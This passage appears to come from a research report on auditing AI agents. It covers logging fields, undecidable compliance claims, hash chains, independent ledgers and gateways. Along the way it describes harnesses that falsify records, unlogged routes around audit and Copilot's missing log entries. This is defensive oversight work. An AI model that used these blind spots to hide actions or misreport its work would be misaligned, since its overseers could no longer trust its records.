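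The proposed records would show whether the late write was permitted if they also covered Alice's own rights. Most of the changes that Kühlewind and Birkholz list, such as a new approval, a narrower scope or an expired grant, affect the authority given to the agent. When an administrator moves Alice to another job, her rights change in a different system, which would also have to produce dated records.

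### The fields a log needs

The AIMS draft on agent identity by Kasselman and colleagues requires deployments to keep enough information to reconstruct an agent's behavior and authorization, and specifies the minimum that audit events must record. The table compares that minimum with what the audit procedure needs.

| Field | What the auditor uses it for | In the AIMS minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identifier | Finding the right ceiling | Yes |
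| User the agent acted for | Finding the right user's permissions | Yes, when there is one |
| Operation and resource | Identifying the permission | Yes |
| Arguments | Checking limits on amounts, recipients or other values | No |
| Time | Choosing the right version of the rights and the policy | Yes |
| Access decision | Comparing the system's decision with the auditor's | Yes |
| Outcome | Establishing that the action took place | No |
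| Policy version | Applying the rules in force at the time | No, although the draft expects deployments to version their policies |
| Changes to permissions | Reconstructing U and A | Partly: it covers revocations and their causes |
| Correlation identifier | Matching the entry with other systems' records | Yes |

The missing arguments are the most serious gap. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao points out that the AIMS fields include the requested action but not values such as an email's recipient. A log could then show that the agent had permission to send email and did so, but not whether any went to a competitor. The sample action record from Kühlewind and Birkholz has the same weakness. It identifies the agent and the user separately, names a calendar service and shows that the agent created an event, but gives no details of the event.

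Companies can record more than the minimum AIMS sets, but they tend to build what a standard requires, even though they need the arguments to check many of the rules they care about. According to a separate IETF draft on authorization evidence, AIMS also doesn't define a signed record of the authorization decision and leaves the format to implementers.

Privacy is a good reason not to log every argument. Arguments can include medical details, personal messages and trade secrets, and a complete log of them would be a target for attackers. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest storing sensitive content elsewhere and putting only its hash in the shared record. A hash is a short value calculated from the content, and it changes if the content changes. An auditor could use the hash to confirm that an attachment was the approved one without reading it. Hashing works less well for checking a payment limit,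 because the auditor needs to know the amount.

The added delay is a weaker objection. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls for Aegis, a tool that some of them built to check agents' calls before they run. That figure includes the time to decide whether to allow the call. Aegis records each call's full arguments, output and policy decision in a signed log.

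### Agent calls logged under the user's name

If a service logs an agent's call as the user's own, the auditor can't complete the first step of the procedure. Suppose the log contains "Alice read payroll at 9:00". The action complied if Alice did it herself, because she has that right, but it violated the rule if the invoice agent did it for her, because payroll is outside the agent's ceiling. The entry is the same in both cases, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the action complied.

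The cloud platforms described earlier do better than this, but their logs need careful reading. AWS CloudTrail records the identity behind each call, the operation, the time and usually the request's parameters. When an agent runs as a session of a role, the entry shows the role and session name. The auditor can link the call to Alice if the company named the session after her or set the optional "source identity" field. If the company uses one session name for everybody and leaves that field empty, the entry doesn't identify the user. CloudTrail records reads of individual stored files only if the company turns that on.

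Microsoft Entra's sign-in logs record that an application obtained a token but not what it then did. A separate log of calls to Microsoft Graph contains the application's identifier, the user's identifier for delegated calls, the token's scopes and the request's URL. It doesn't contain the request body, where an application puts an email's recipients. An auditor could tell from this log that the agent sent an email for Alice but would have to find the recipient in the mail system's records.

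GitHub's audit log lists the user as the actor when an app uses a user access token. Another field shows that the request came through a GitHub App, but an auditor who searches only by actor will see the agent's work as the user's.

The log entries don't fully record what the user and the agent were allowed to do at the time. The auditor has to reconstruct that from records of changes to roles, policies and grants. The platforms may delete these records after some months, in which case the auditor needs copies that the company exported earlier.

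### The missing Copilot entries

A platform can also omit a log entry that its customers expect. When Microsoft 365 Copilot summarizes a file for a user, the audit log should show that Copilot accessed the file. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported that this entry was missing if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. An employee could therefore read a confidential document through Copilot without leaving the usual record.

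Microsoft fixed the fault that month and rated it "important". According to Korman, the company said it wouldn't issue a public vulnerability number or notify customers. That is hard to defend, because customers who had relied on the log for an investigation needed to know that it might lack entries, even though the fix needed no action from them.

The fault affected the record and not the permission check, so it didn't let users read files they couldn't otherwise open. But for the period before the fix, an auditor can't treat the lack of a Copilot entry as proof that nobody read a file.

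### How one missing field makes a policy undecidable

Nian and colleagues prove that a single missing field can make a policy impossible to check, however many events the log contains. Let F be the fields that a policy requires. Let S be the recorded steps that could help to decide whether the agent followed the policy, including any approval steps. Then:

**if some field in F is missing from every step in S, the verdict is undecidable**

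One example is a log that records every call an agent makes to a database but omits the query and the data returned. A dashboard might show this log as complete. But if the policy forbids the agent to read certain customers' records, an auditor can't check any of the calls against it, and collecting more entries in the same format wouldn't help.

The proof is short because most of the result follows from the meaning of "required". A field may be required for one verdict and not another, so an auditor can find some violations in a log with missing fields even when they can't confirm compliance. If an entry for reading payroll identifies the invoice agent but lacks the user's name, the auditor can still return "violates", since payroll is outside that agent's ceiling whoever it was working for. But they can't return "complies" for a ledger write without knowing the user.

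The log should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the content and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the successful email, the auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed a problem or found a way around the rule.

Later analysis can recover some missing information. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text agents generate. In tests with four to six agents, an auditor could use these signals to attribute about 82–87% of the text to the right agent without the usual logs. This could help establish which agent wrote a leaked report. The signals don't show what permissions the agent had or whether anyone approved its actions, so an undecidable policy remains undecidable.

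### An older method for incomplete logs

Auditors faced the same problem in hospitals before they did with agents. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) present an algorithm that checks as much of a policy as the current log allows and returns the rest to be checked later. They designed it for rules such as those in HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

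The algorithm treats each fact as true, false or unknown. Datta, Blocki and colleagues explain in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* that some facts stay unknown even in a well-kept log, because a policy may depend on future events, the purpose of a disclosure, or what somebody believed. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital report a death to the police if it suspects a crime, but a program can't determine from the log whether the hospital suspected one.

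A simplified version of one of the examples from Garg and colleagues says that a hospital may send a patient's health information only if:

**(the recipient is the patient's doctor ∧ the purpose is treatment) ∨ the patient consented earlier**

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Suppose the log shows that the recipient is the patient's doctor and that the patient never consented. The algorithm fills in those facts, which leaves only "the purpose is treatment" for a person to decide. If the recipient weren't the patient's doctor, the whole condition would be false, and the algorithm would find the violation without human judgment.

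In general, the algorithm takes a log L and a policy φ and returns a residual policy φ′, which contains whatever remains to be checked:

**reduce(L, φ) = φ′**

Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, that the residual policy contains only facts that the log doesn't settle, and that any extension of the log satisfies the residual policy exactly when it satisfies the original one. To make sure that the algorithm finishes, they restrict the form of policies. A rule about "every message" covers infinitely many possible messages, but the algorithm has to check only the ones that the hospital sent.

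The method fits the late write well. Suppose the auditor has the agent's full log and its ceiling for December 7, but Alice's permission history only up to 9:00. The policy requires that she could write to the ledger whenever the agent did so for her. The algorithm reduces this to two conditions:

**Alice could write at 9:03 ∧ Alice could write at 9:10**

When the rest of the history arrives, the first condition is true and the second is false, so the agent violated the policy. The auditor doesn't have to recheck anything else.

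Garg and colleagues examined all 84 HIPAA clauses about sending health information. They estimate that the algorithm could automatically check every part of 17 clauses and at least 80% of the parts in another 24. People would have to do more of the checking for the remaining 43. The intersection rule should need less human judgment than HIPAA, because a system can look up roles, limits and dates. However, a person would still have to judge any task limit that depends on what the user meant.

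Datta and colleagues developed a second algorithm for the conditions that people must judge. It learns from past audits how often to inspect each kind of case, given the audit budget and the likely cost of violations.

*Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) reports an implementation of the first algorithm and tests on simulated logs against the HIPAA rules. It concludes that the method is fast enough for practical use. Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues later sped it up in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* by saving useful facts as events arrive, where possible, instead of searching the whole log each time. On artificial logs, their version ran up to 6.5 times faster for HIPAA policies and up to 1.5 times faster for policies from a US financial privacy law. Saving facts didn't always help, because the work is wasted if no later check uses them.

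Simulated logs are a fair test of speed, but they don't show whether real systems record enough information. *Correct Audit Logging* (Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka, 2016) reports that major health record systems didn't log enough to determine whether hospitals complied with HIPAA. The method also relies on labels in the log, such as a message's stated purpose, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that senders may describe a message's contents inaccurately. An agent's log has the same weakness if the agent decides which of its actions to label as work for Alice.

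### What makes a claim auditable

Companies usually make claims about all of an agent's actions, such as "our agent never exceeds its user's rights". To check one, an auditor must know exactly what it covers. Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records required, who writes each one, and that the auditor can obtain them
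- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "our agent is safe" meets none of these requirements. For the invoice agent, a claim that meets them might be "every ledger entry the agent made for Alice in December was within her rights and the agent's ceiling when it was made, under version 12 of the access policy". The company would also name the records needed to check the claim, which are the ledger's log, the permission history and the policy archive, and the team responsible for each.

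Zhao adapts the idea from professional assurance, where a practitioner must ask before accepting a job whether suitable criteria exist and whether evidence can be obtained. Fixing the rule in advance also prevents a company from redefining "approval" after it learns which approvals are missing.

For a claim that every action met a policy, there are again three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim violated the policy.
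- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records include every action the claim covers, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** neither of the above. The auditor should name the record that would have settled the question.

An auditable claim can still become undecidable, for example if someone loses a log that was available when the company made the claim.

### A claim about external emails

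Zhao illustrates the verdicts with a firm whose agent summarizes legal documents and emails them. The records are invented for teaching, so the example shows how the method works but not how often real companies could use it.

The firm says that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is narrower. It covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, and the test is whether each one complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. The policy lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

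The auditor uses three records: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

In **state A**, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent may email any address and that the firm has set up an approval step. The email permission is worrying because the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. But the configuration doesn't show what the agent sent, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true.

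In **state B**, the auditor has all three records for one email. The authorization server logged a user's approval of a particular recipient and attachment at 10:02:11. The agent's log refers to that approval. The gateway logged delivery to the same recipient at 10:02:15, and the hash it calculated from the attachment matches that of the approved one. This email therefore complied with P-7, but the claim about March isn't supported until the auditor has matched every other delivery too.

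In **state C**, the agent's log for a different email contains a confirmation under the user's name from the agent's chat window, but no grant. The gateway shows that the email went to an outside address with the attachment the agent recorded. The authorization server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have approved a grant, and it has none for this email. The email violated P-7 and contradicts the claim about March.

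In **state D**, the agent's log entry for another email contains neither a grant nor an identifier to match it with other records. The firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The lost log may have contained a valid grant, so the auditor can't call the email a violation. The auditor should classify the email as undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure.

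The agent's log contains no grant for the email in either state C or state D. The two states get different verdicts because a grant's absence from the record where it should appear is evidence that none was given only if that record is complete.

### Why one exception is enough

The claim is about every email, so the email in state C makes it false even if the firm handled all the others properly. The auditor doesn't need to find the missing log from state D first, because nothing in it could change the verdict on state C. Support is much harder to establish. If the agent sent 500 emails and the auditor can match only 499 to valid grants, the auditor can't give a verdict of "supported".

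Zhao proves that the contradiction is sound if the email was really sent, the claim covers it, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. The proof assumes that whoever runs the authorization server and the gateway keeps accurate records. It does not address whether an auditor can rely on that assumption, or on the agent's log including every action.

The rule gives a firm with one unapproved email in 10,000 the same verdict as a firm with 5,000. Zhao leaves aside how serious an error must be to matter, which professional auditors consider. An auditor should therefore report the number and type of exceptions alongside the verdict. A firm that can't promise that every email had a grant could make a weaker claim, such as that at least 99% did.

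### Why a confirmation isn't a grant

The email in state C fails the check even though the user apparently clicked "approve", because the agent's own interface wrote that confirmation. It shows only that the interface logged a click under the user's account. A separate server issues a grant after the user signs in, and under P-7 the grant specifies the recipient and the attachment, so an auditor can compare those details with the delivery. The confirmation lacks those details and shows only that somebody agreed to "send the email".

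Kasselman and colleagues draw the same distinction in AIMS, but the missing grant is a violation because of P-7. If another firm's policy accepted confirmations in the chat window, the same email might comply. That policy would be easier to satisfy but would give an outsider much weaker evidence.

Despite the verdict, the user may have wanted to send the email and approved it in good faith after reading it carefully. Someone can also approve a formal grant without reading it. Neither the confirmation nor the grant shows what the person understood, so an auditor shouldn't use either as proof of careful human oversight. Zhao recommends asking people to approve a defined batch through the authorization server instead of confirming each action in the agent's interface.

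### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs. Zhao reports that under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. The duty applies from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

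Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to. An agent that ranks job applicants could qualify, while one that enters supplier invoices probably wouldn't.

Zhao objects that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A law that covers both hiring software and medical devices would struggle to list every field, so technical standards will have to supply much of the detail. Until they do, a company could log actions automatically and still be unable to show who received an email or whether anyone had approved it.

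## Whether the log is complete and true

An auditor can check only logged actions against Alice's rights and the agent's ceiling. The harness that runs the agent usually writes the log. If it leaves out the payroll read, every remaining entry may comply, and the auditor will find nothing wrong.

Financial auditors distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (no event is missing). Zhao applies both tests to agents. The usual technical protections for logs show only whether anyone has changed the entries since the harness wrote them.

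### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

**h(i) = hash of (h(i − 1), entry i)**

If someone changes an amount in the third entry of a 500-entry log, that entry no longer matches its hash. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate that hash and the 497 after it, which is easy for anyone who controls the whole file.

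A digital signature prevents this unless the person also has the signing key. But a harness that has the key can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a signed chain. Verification caught forged signatures and changes to an entry's agent, time, tool or arguments. It didn't catch entries being deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Whoever controls such a log can therefore remove records of the agent's latest actions without being detected. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway inside the operating system that adds every decision to a chain, but it starts a new chain after each restart. The loss of a whole session could also go undetected, because the other sessions' chains would remain intact.

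An external checkpoint addresses both problems. At 10:00, the company might send another party the number of entries and the latest hash. If someone later rewrites or deletes any of those entries, the log will no longer match the checkpoint. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that makes its latest hash available so that operators can save it in a public log or in storage that nobody can overwrite. According to the paper, without such a copy, a sufficiently privileged person could rewrite the whole log undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes putting the checkpoints on a blockchain.

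| Protection | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | A changed entry, if nobody recalculated the later hashes | A fully rewritten chain, or entries cut from the end |
| Signed hash chain | Changes by anyone who lacks the key | A log rewritten by whoever has the key, or entries cut from the end |
| Checkpoint held by another party | Later changes to anything the checkpoint covers | Changes made before the checkpoint, or to entries added after it |

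None of these protections ensures that the original entry is true. A harness that writes 9,400 to the ledger and 4,900 to its log can still chain, sign and checkpoint the false log entry.

### Four deliveries and three log entries

Zhao's example of a firm whose agent emails legal documents includes a further case, state E. Policy P-7 requires an approved grant for external emails with attachments. The agent's log contains three such emails, and its signatures and hash chain verify, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account.

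The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that the harness doesn't log, or the harness may have dropped the entry. A person using the same account may also have sent it. Nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint, so someone could have rewritten the log and signed it again.

The authorization server has no grant for the fourth email, but P-7 covers only emails that the agent sent. We therefore can't tell whether the email violated P-7 until another record identifies the sender. Zhao suggests that the gateway record which program sent each message. If the agent sent the email and the grant log was complete, the firm's claim that it followed P-7 would be false.

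The auditor could not have detected a problem from the signed log alone, and found the fourth email only because another system had recorded it.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that no analysis of the agent's own log can solve this problem. The proof assumes the following:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may leave out actions but never records one it didn't take.
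- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner gave it.

Zhao calls each possible history of the period, together with its records, a world. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true and "contradicted" only in worlds where it is false.

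In world 1, the agent sends emails a and b, which both have valid grants. In world 2, it also sends email c, which has no grant, and leaves c out of its log. The firm's claim is true in world 1 and false in world 2, but the agent's log is the same in both. If the auditor reads only that log:

**records(world 1) = records(world 2), so verdict(world 1) = verdict(world 2)**

"Supported" would be wrong in world 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable" in both.

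Zhao draws the corollary that a sound rule can never return "supported" if, whatever happened, the agent could have committed one more violation without changing the independent records that the auditor reads. This condition always holds when the auditor reads only the agent's log. It can also hold when the auditor has an independent record of the wrong thing, such as a mail gateway's log for a claim about payroll.

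It also follows that signatures, hash chains and even independent checkpoints can't justify "supported" if they cover only entries that the audited party submitted. If that party leaves out email c, the entries and the checkpoint don't change, so everything still verifies. Approval records can't justify "supported" either if only the agent's team recorded them, or if the independent record omits the recipient that the person approved, because the same records could exist even if nobody approved the email.

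The assumption that the audited party never invents entries is unrealistic, since a harness could record a safety check that it never ran. Without that assumption, more sequences of events could have produced the same records, so compliance is harder to establish. Findings of violation that depend on the agent's own entries also become weaker.

Soundness allows no wrong verdicts, whereas auditors usually accept some risk of error. They might judge that a log is probably complete if the harness has been reliable before, but the evidence for that reliability has to come from comparing earlier logs with something the harness didn't write.

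### Hash chains on false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider can learn from the logs that real harnesses write. The title comes from the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct doesn't prove what it did.

They first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a log that the software only adds to, and the other thirteen do not. One of the three also calculates a checksum over its log.

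A language model made these judgments and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen frameworks and gave the sixteenth partial credit. People checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The sample leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider and made it write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs, it left one of the model's replies out of the record. In the other 14, it added a statement the model never made, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records, as the theory predicts, because the harness calculated the hashes after falsifying the content.

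Records can also be incomplete without anyone interfering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It can also reject a call because of its arguments without recording the call or the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records were missing 37 of the model's 412 tool calls. The missing calls came from 19 of the runs.

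SWE-agent refused these calls, so they probably did no harm. They could still matter in a permissions audit, because an agent that repeatedly tries to read payroll and fails is worth investigating. Most records had no such gaps. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with their own outside log and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

### How well readers notice changes

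A careful reader might notice that a record doesn't make sense. To test this, Dai and colleagues took 115 records of coding tasks and made an altered copy of each, using a script that removed, changed or added a message or tool output. They refined the script until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one.

Three language models then read each version in a separate session. Twenty people also took part, three per version, with the majority deciding.

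| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but mainly because it tended to flag logs whether or not they had been altered. Claude best balanced catching alterations against avoiding false alarms, but its false alarms would still be a problem if alterations were rare. If 100 of 10,000 logs were altered, Claude would, at these rates, flag about 49 of them and 495 clean ones, so about 9% of its warnings would be correct.

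The models did much better at explaining what had gone wrong in the code, naming the fault in 74–91% of runs with the record and in at most 17% with only the final code. But each model overestimated the share of its citations that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A confident and correct explanation of a log is therefore not a sign that the log is accurate.

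Dai and colleagues also asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether the aider records were faithful. Neither could detect when a reply was missing. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both did much better with the invented statement about the tests, partly because the records contained no output from any such tests. Claude flagged the statement every time and DeepSeek 11 times out of 14.

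More capable models may notice more inconsistencies. But if an omission leaves a record that an honest run could also have produced, Zhao's proof applies and no reader can detect the omission.

### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues address this with a second log that the harness can't write to or change. They call it a ledger, but it is unrelated to the accounting ledger that Alice's agent uses. Every harness has to send messages to a model and act on a computer, so this ledger records both. One program between the harness and the model stores every request and reply. Another records each process that starts and each file that changes.

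Software then compares the two accounts in both directions:

- A message in the outside ledger but not in the harness's record is an omission.
- A message in the harness's record but not in the outside ledger is an invention or an alteration.

Each record format needs a 15-to-26-line rule to split the record into comparable pieces. Each format may also need exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

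On the 28 false aider records, this comparison found every omission and invention. For a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules in advance and then ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5, from a company whose models they hadn't used in the earlier runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented or altered text in 84 clean records. It correctly reported missing messages in 15 of the 84, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

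Another test used 115 altered records that Dai and colleagues had not used to write the comparison rules. The comparison found 109 of the alterations. Its false-alarm rate is less certain in this test, because it flagged one of 115 clean records with the final list of exemptions but 37 with only the exemptions chosen beforehand. This makes the GPT-5.5 test better evidence.

A check that never raises false alarms might be too lenient. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean records with the outside ledger from a different task, and the software flagged all 199.

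They also gave a language model the rules and asked it to add false material that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine message from the same run succeeded, because the comparison checked only whether the message had occurred, not how many times. After a one-line fix, the software caught all 50 attempts in a second round, including 19 that repeated messages. The stricter version also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

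A harness could also give the model false information. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues tried to change a failed test's output to a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The change took effect in 11 runs, leaving the same false result in the stored messages and the record. The comparison detected it in all 11 because the outside ledger had separately recorded that the test process ended with an error. The comparison raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

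This is strong evidence that a second record works, but only for short coding tasks in a controlled sandbox, where no run lasted more than seven minutes. The outside ledger also doesn't establish who an agent was working for or what that person was allowed to do. For Alice's invoice agent, it could show that the model requested a ledger entry at 9:10, but not that Alice had lost permission five minutes earlier.

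### Gateways that record every action

In a company, a gateway between the agent and its tools could keep the second record. The system in *aiAuthZ* runs on a separate machine from the agent, and the agent has neither the keys nor the policy. The system logs every decision about a tool call, so an auditor can also find refused attempts.

A gateway adds little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call for their tool Aegis. This includes extracting text from the call's arguments, sending it to Aegis over a network connection, looking for signs of risk and applying the policy. The delay exceeded 14.7 milliseconds for the slowest 5% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for the slowest 1%. At the median, 200 calls would add about 1.7 seconds. A call that Aegis holds for human approval would take much longer.

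Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These results show that checking and recording calls is practical, but not that the resulting log is complete. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully audited a working system.

A gateway's log counts as independent only if the agent's team can't control it. If the same team runs Aegis and has its signing key, the team can change the log and sign it again. For the log to be complete, the gateway must also be the only route to the resource. If the agent has a password that works directly on the payroll system, the log may be missing the payroll read even if it records everything else correctly.

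### Signed records of authorization

Several proposals at the IETF would give auditors signed evidence that someone authorized an action. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes a record called a Permit. Its companion draft, *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, defines the Permit's contents. The system works in three steps:

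1. Before the agent's request goes out, a policy engine decides whether to allow it, deny it or ask for more evidence.
2. The system signs a Permit that contains the decision and a hash of the request.
3. After sending the request, the system creates a Closure Record with a hash of what it sent.

If the hashes match, the authorized request and the recorded one are the same. A log that says only "payment allowed" can't establish that.

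The hash covers the body of the request but not its destination. A deployment can add a separate signature to cover the destination, but Munoz's implementation doesn't. The implementation also leaves out the field for the user the agent is acting for. Without that field, an auditor could confirm that a policy allowed the invoice agent to write to the ledger, but couldn't tell whether the agent did so for Alice or Priya.

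Anyone who steals the issuer's signing key can forge Permits. Even genuine Permits don't show actions the agent took without requesting a Permit, so the auditor would still need the ledger's own log. The July 2026 draft is an individual proposal without a working group's backing, and it expires on January 19, 2027.

*Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would instead put proof of the user's consent in the access token, which could help support the claim that a person approved an action. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that the agent's operator issue signed records of the actions themselves. The signature would make it hard for the operator to deny a record later, but an auditor would need another source to find actions that the operator never recorded.

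### Right to History

People who run agents on their own computers have no security team or mail gateway to keep a second record. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that they are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything an agent does on their hardware, and presents a program called PunkGo to provide it.

PunkGo stores its log in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, represents the whole log. To prove that an entry is in the log, PunkGo provides the other hashes needed to compute the root from that entry. A log of 10,000 entries needs at most 14 of them, or 448 bytes, so an auditor can check one entry without downloading the rest. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains yesterday's log unchanged.

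In Zhang's tests, PunkGo took about 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds to process an action and handled about 400 actions per second. When Zhang changed an entry directly in storage, the proof for that entry failed.

The agent performs each action itself and then reports the result to PunkGo, which checks the report's format but not its truth. An agent could report that it saved a file that it had deleted. It could also act without reporting anything, unless another component prevented that. The record is complete only for actions that enter PunkGo's process and pass its checks.

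PunkGo doesn't log refused actions by default either. In one test, an agent made 15 permitted requests and 5 forbidden ones, and the log contained only the permitted ones. Zhang suggests an option to record refusals, which would be sensible to have on by default for an audit.

Anyone with full administrator access to the computer can stop PunkGo, edit the log and rebuild the tree. An outsider would need an earlier root to detect this. PunkGo can export signed roots, but the user has to publish them or send them to someone. PunkGo therefore gives outsiders better protection against later changes, but not yet an independent record of what the agent did.

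### Privacy and retention

The outside ledger in *Hearsay* is the most useful second record, but also the most intrusive, because it stores every message between the harness and the model. For the invoice agent, this would include suppliers' bank details and every document the model read. The ledger also took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although Dai and colleagues say that less repetition would have reduced this to 1.08 times.

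Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed to decide the claim, and that the company limit who can access the record and how long it is kept. For a claim about emails, the gateway could store the sender, recipient, time and a hash of the attachment, but not the message. This is a good compromise when the company knows in advance which claims it will have to prove, but an investigator with a new question may find that the field they need is missing.

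Even short records can reveal a lot when combined. Munoz warns that identifiers for agents, policies and resources can let a reader link many requests and re-identify an agent. A user's name is a more direct privacy problem, and Munoz suggests using a pseudonym where the reader doesn't need the real identity.

Privacy law may require a company to delete personal data, while an auditor needs an unbroken log. Zhang notes that the EU's AI Act also requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. The *aiAuthZ* system meets both needs by calculating its chain from hashes of the sensitive content. After the retention period, it erases the content but keeps the hashes and decisions, so the chain can still be verified.

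After that, an auditor can confirm that the system allowed a payment but may no longer be able to check the amount. A hash may also fail to hide a short value, because someone can hash every plausible amount and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to the amount before hashing prevents this.

### Trusting the second writer

An auditor who relies on a second record must instead trust whoever controls it. Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the sandbox is honest, because that operator could rewrite the outside ledger. They checked the ledger against the model provider's copies, which the operator couldn't change. All 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 test matched exactly.

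This check isn't always available. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, though all of those copies matched. A company that runs a model on its own computers has no outside provider to ask. The provider has only the messages, so it can't confirm which commands the harness ran or which files it changed.

Zhao's model treats a gateway as independent if another team in the same firm runs it. That is reasonable when the concern is a faulty agent or one careless team. It isn't enough for a regulator who suspects the whole company, because senior managers may control both teams. A bank's payment records or the emails a customer received would be better evidence, since the company can't rewrite them.

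### Actions that reach neither record

Two records can agree and still both omit an action. Zhao's firm can compare the agent's log with the firm's mail gateway records, but neither would show a document that the agent uploaded through a personal webmail account in a browser. Comparing the two can't reveal such uploads, so the firm has to prevent them or find another record that covers them.

Dai and colleagues closed off such routes in the GPT-5.5 test. Each harness ran in an isolated network whose only exit was the program that recorded its messages, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A company could do the same for an agent with a few known tools, but it would be much harder for a general assistant that needs to browse the web.

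This gap is more serious for some claims than for others. Every entry the invoice agent makes has to go into the accounting system, so that system's own log can serve as a second record for a claim about ledger entries. If another team runs the system and nobody can change its database without leaving a record, an auditor can start from its log and trace every entry back to the agent. A claim that the agent never disclosed a contract is harder to support, because the contract could leave by email, a web form, a chat message or a call to another agent. The company would need a reliable record of each route.
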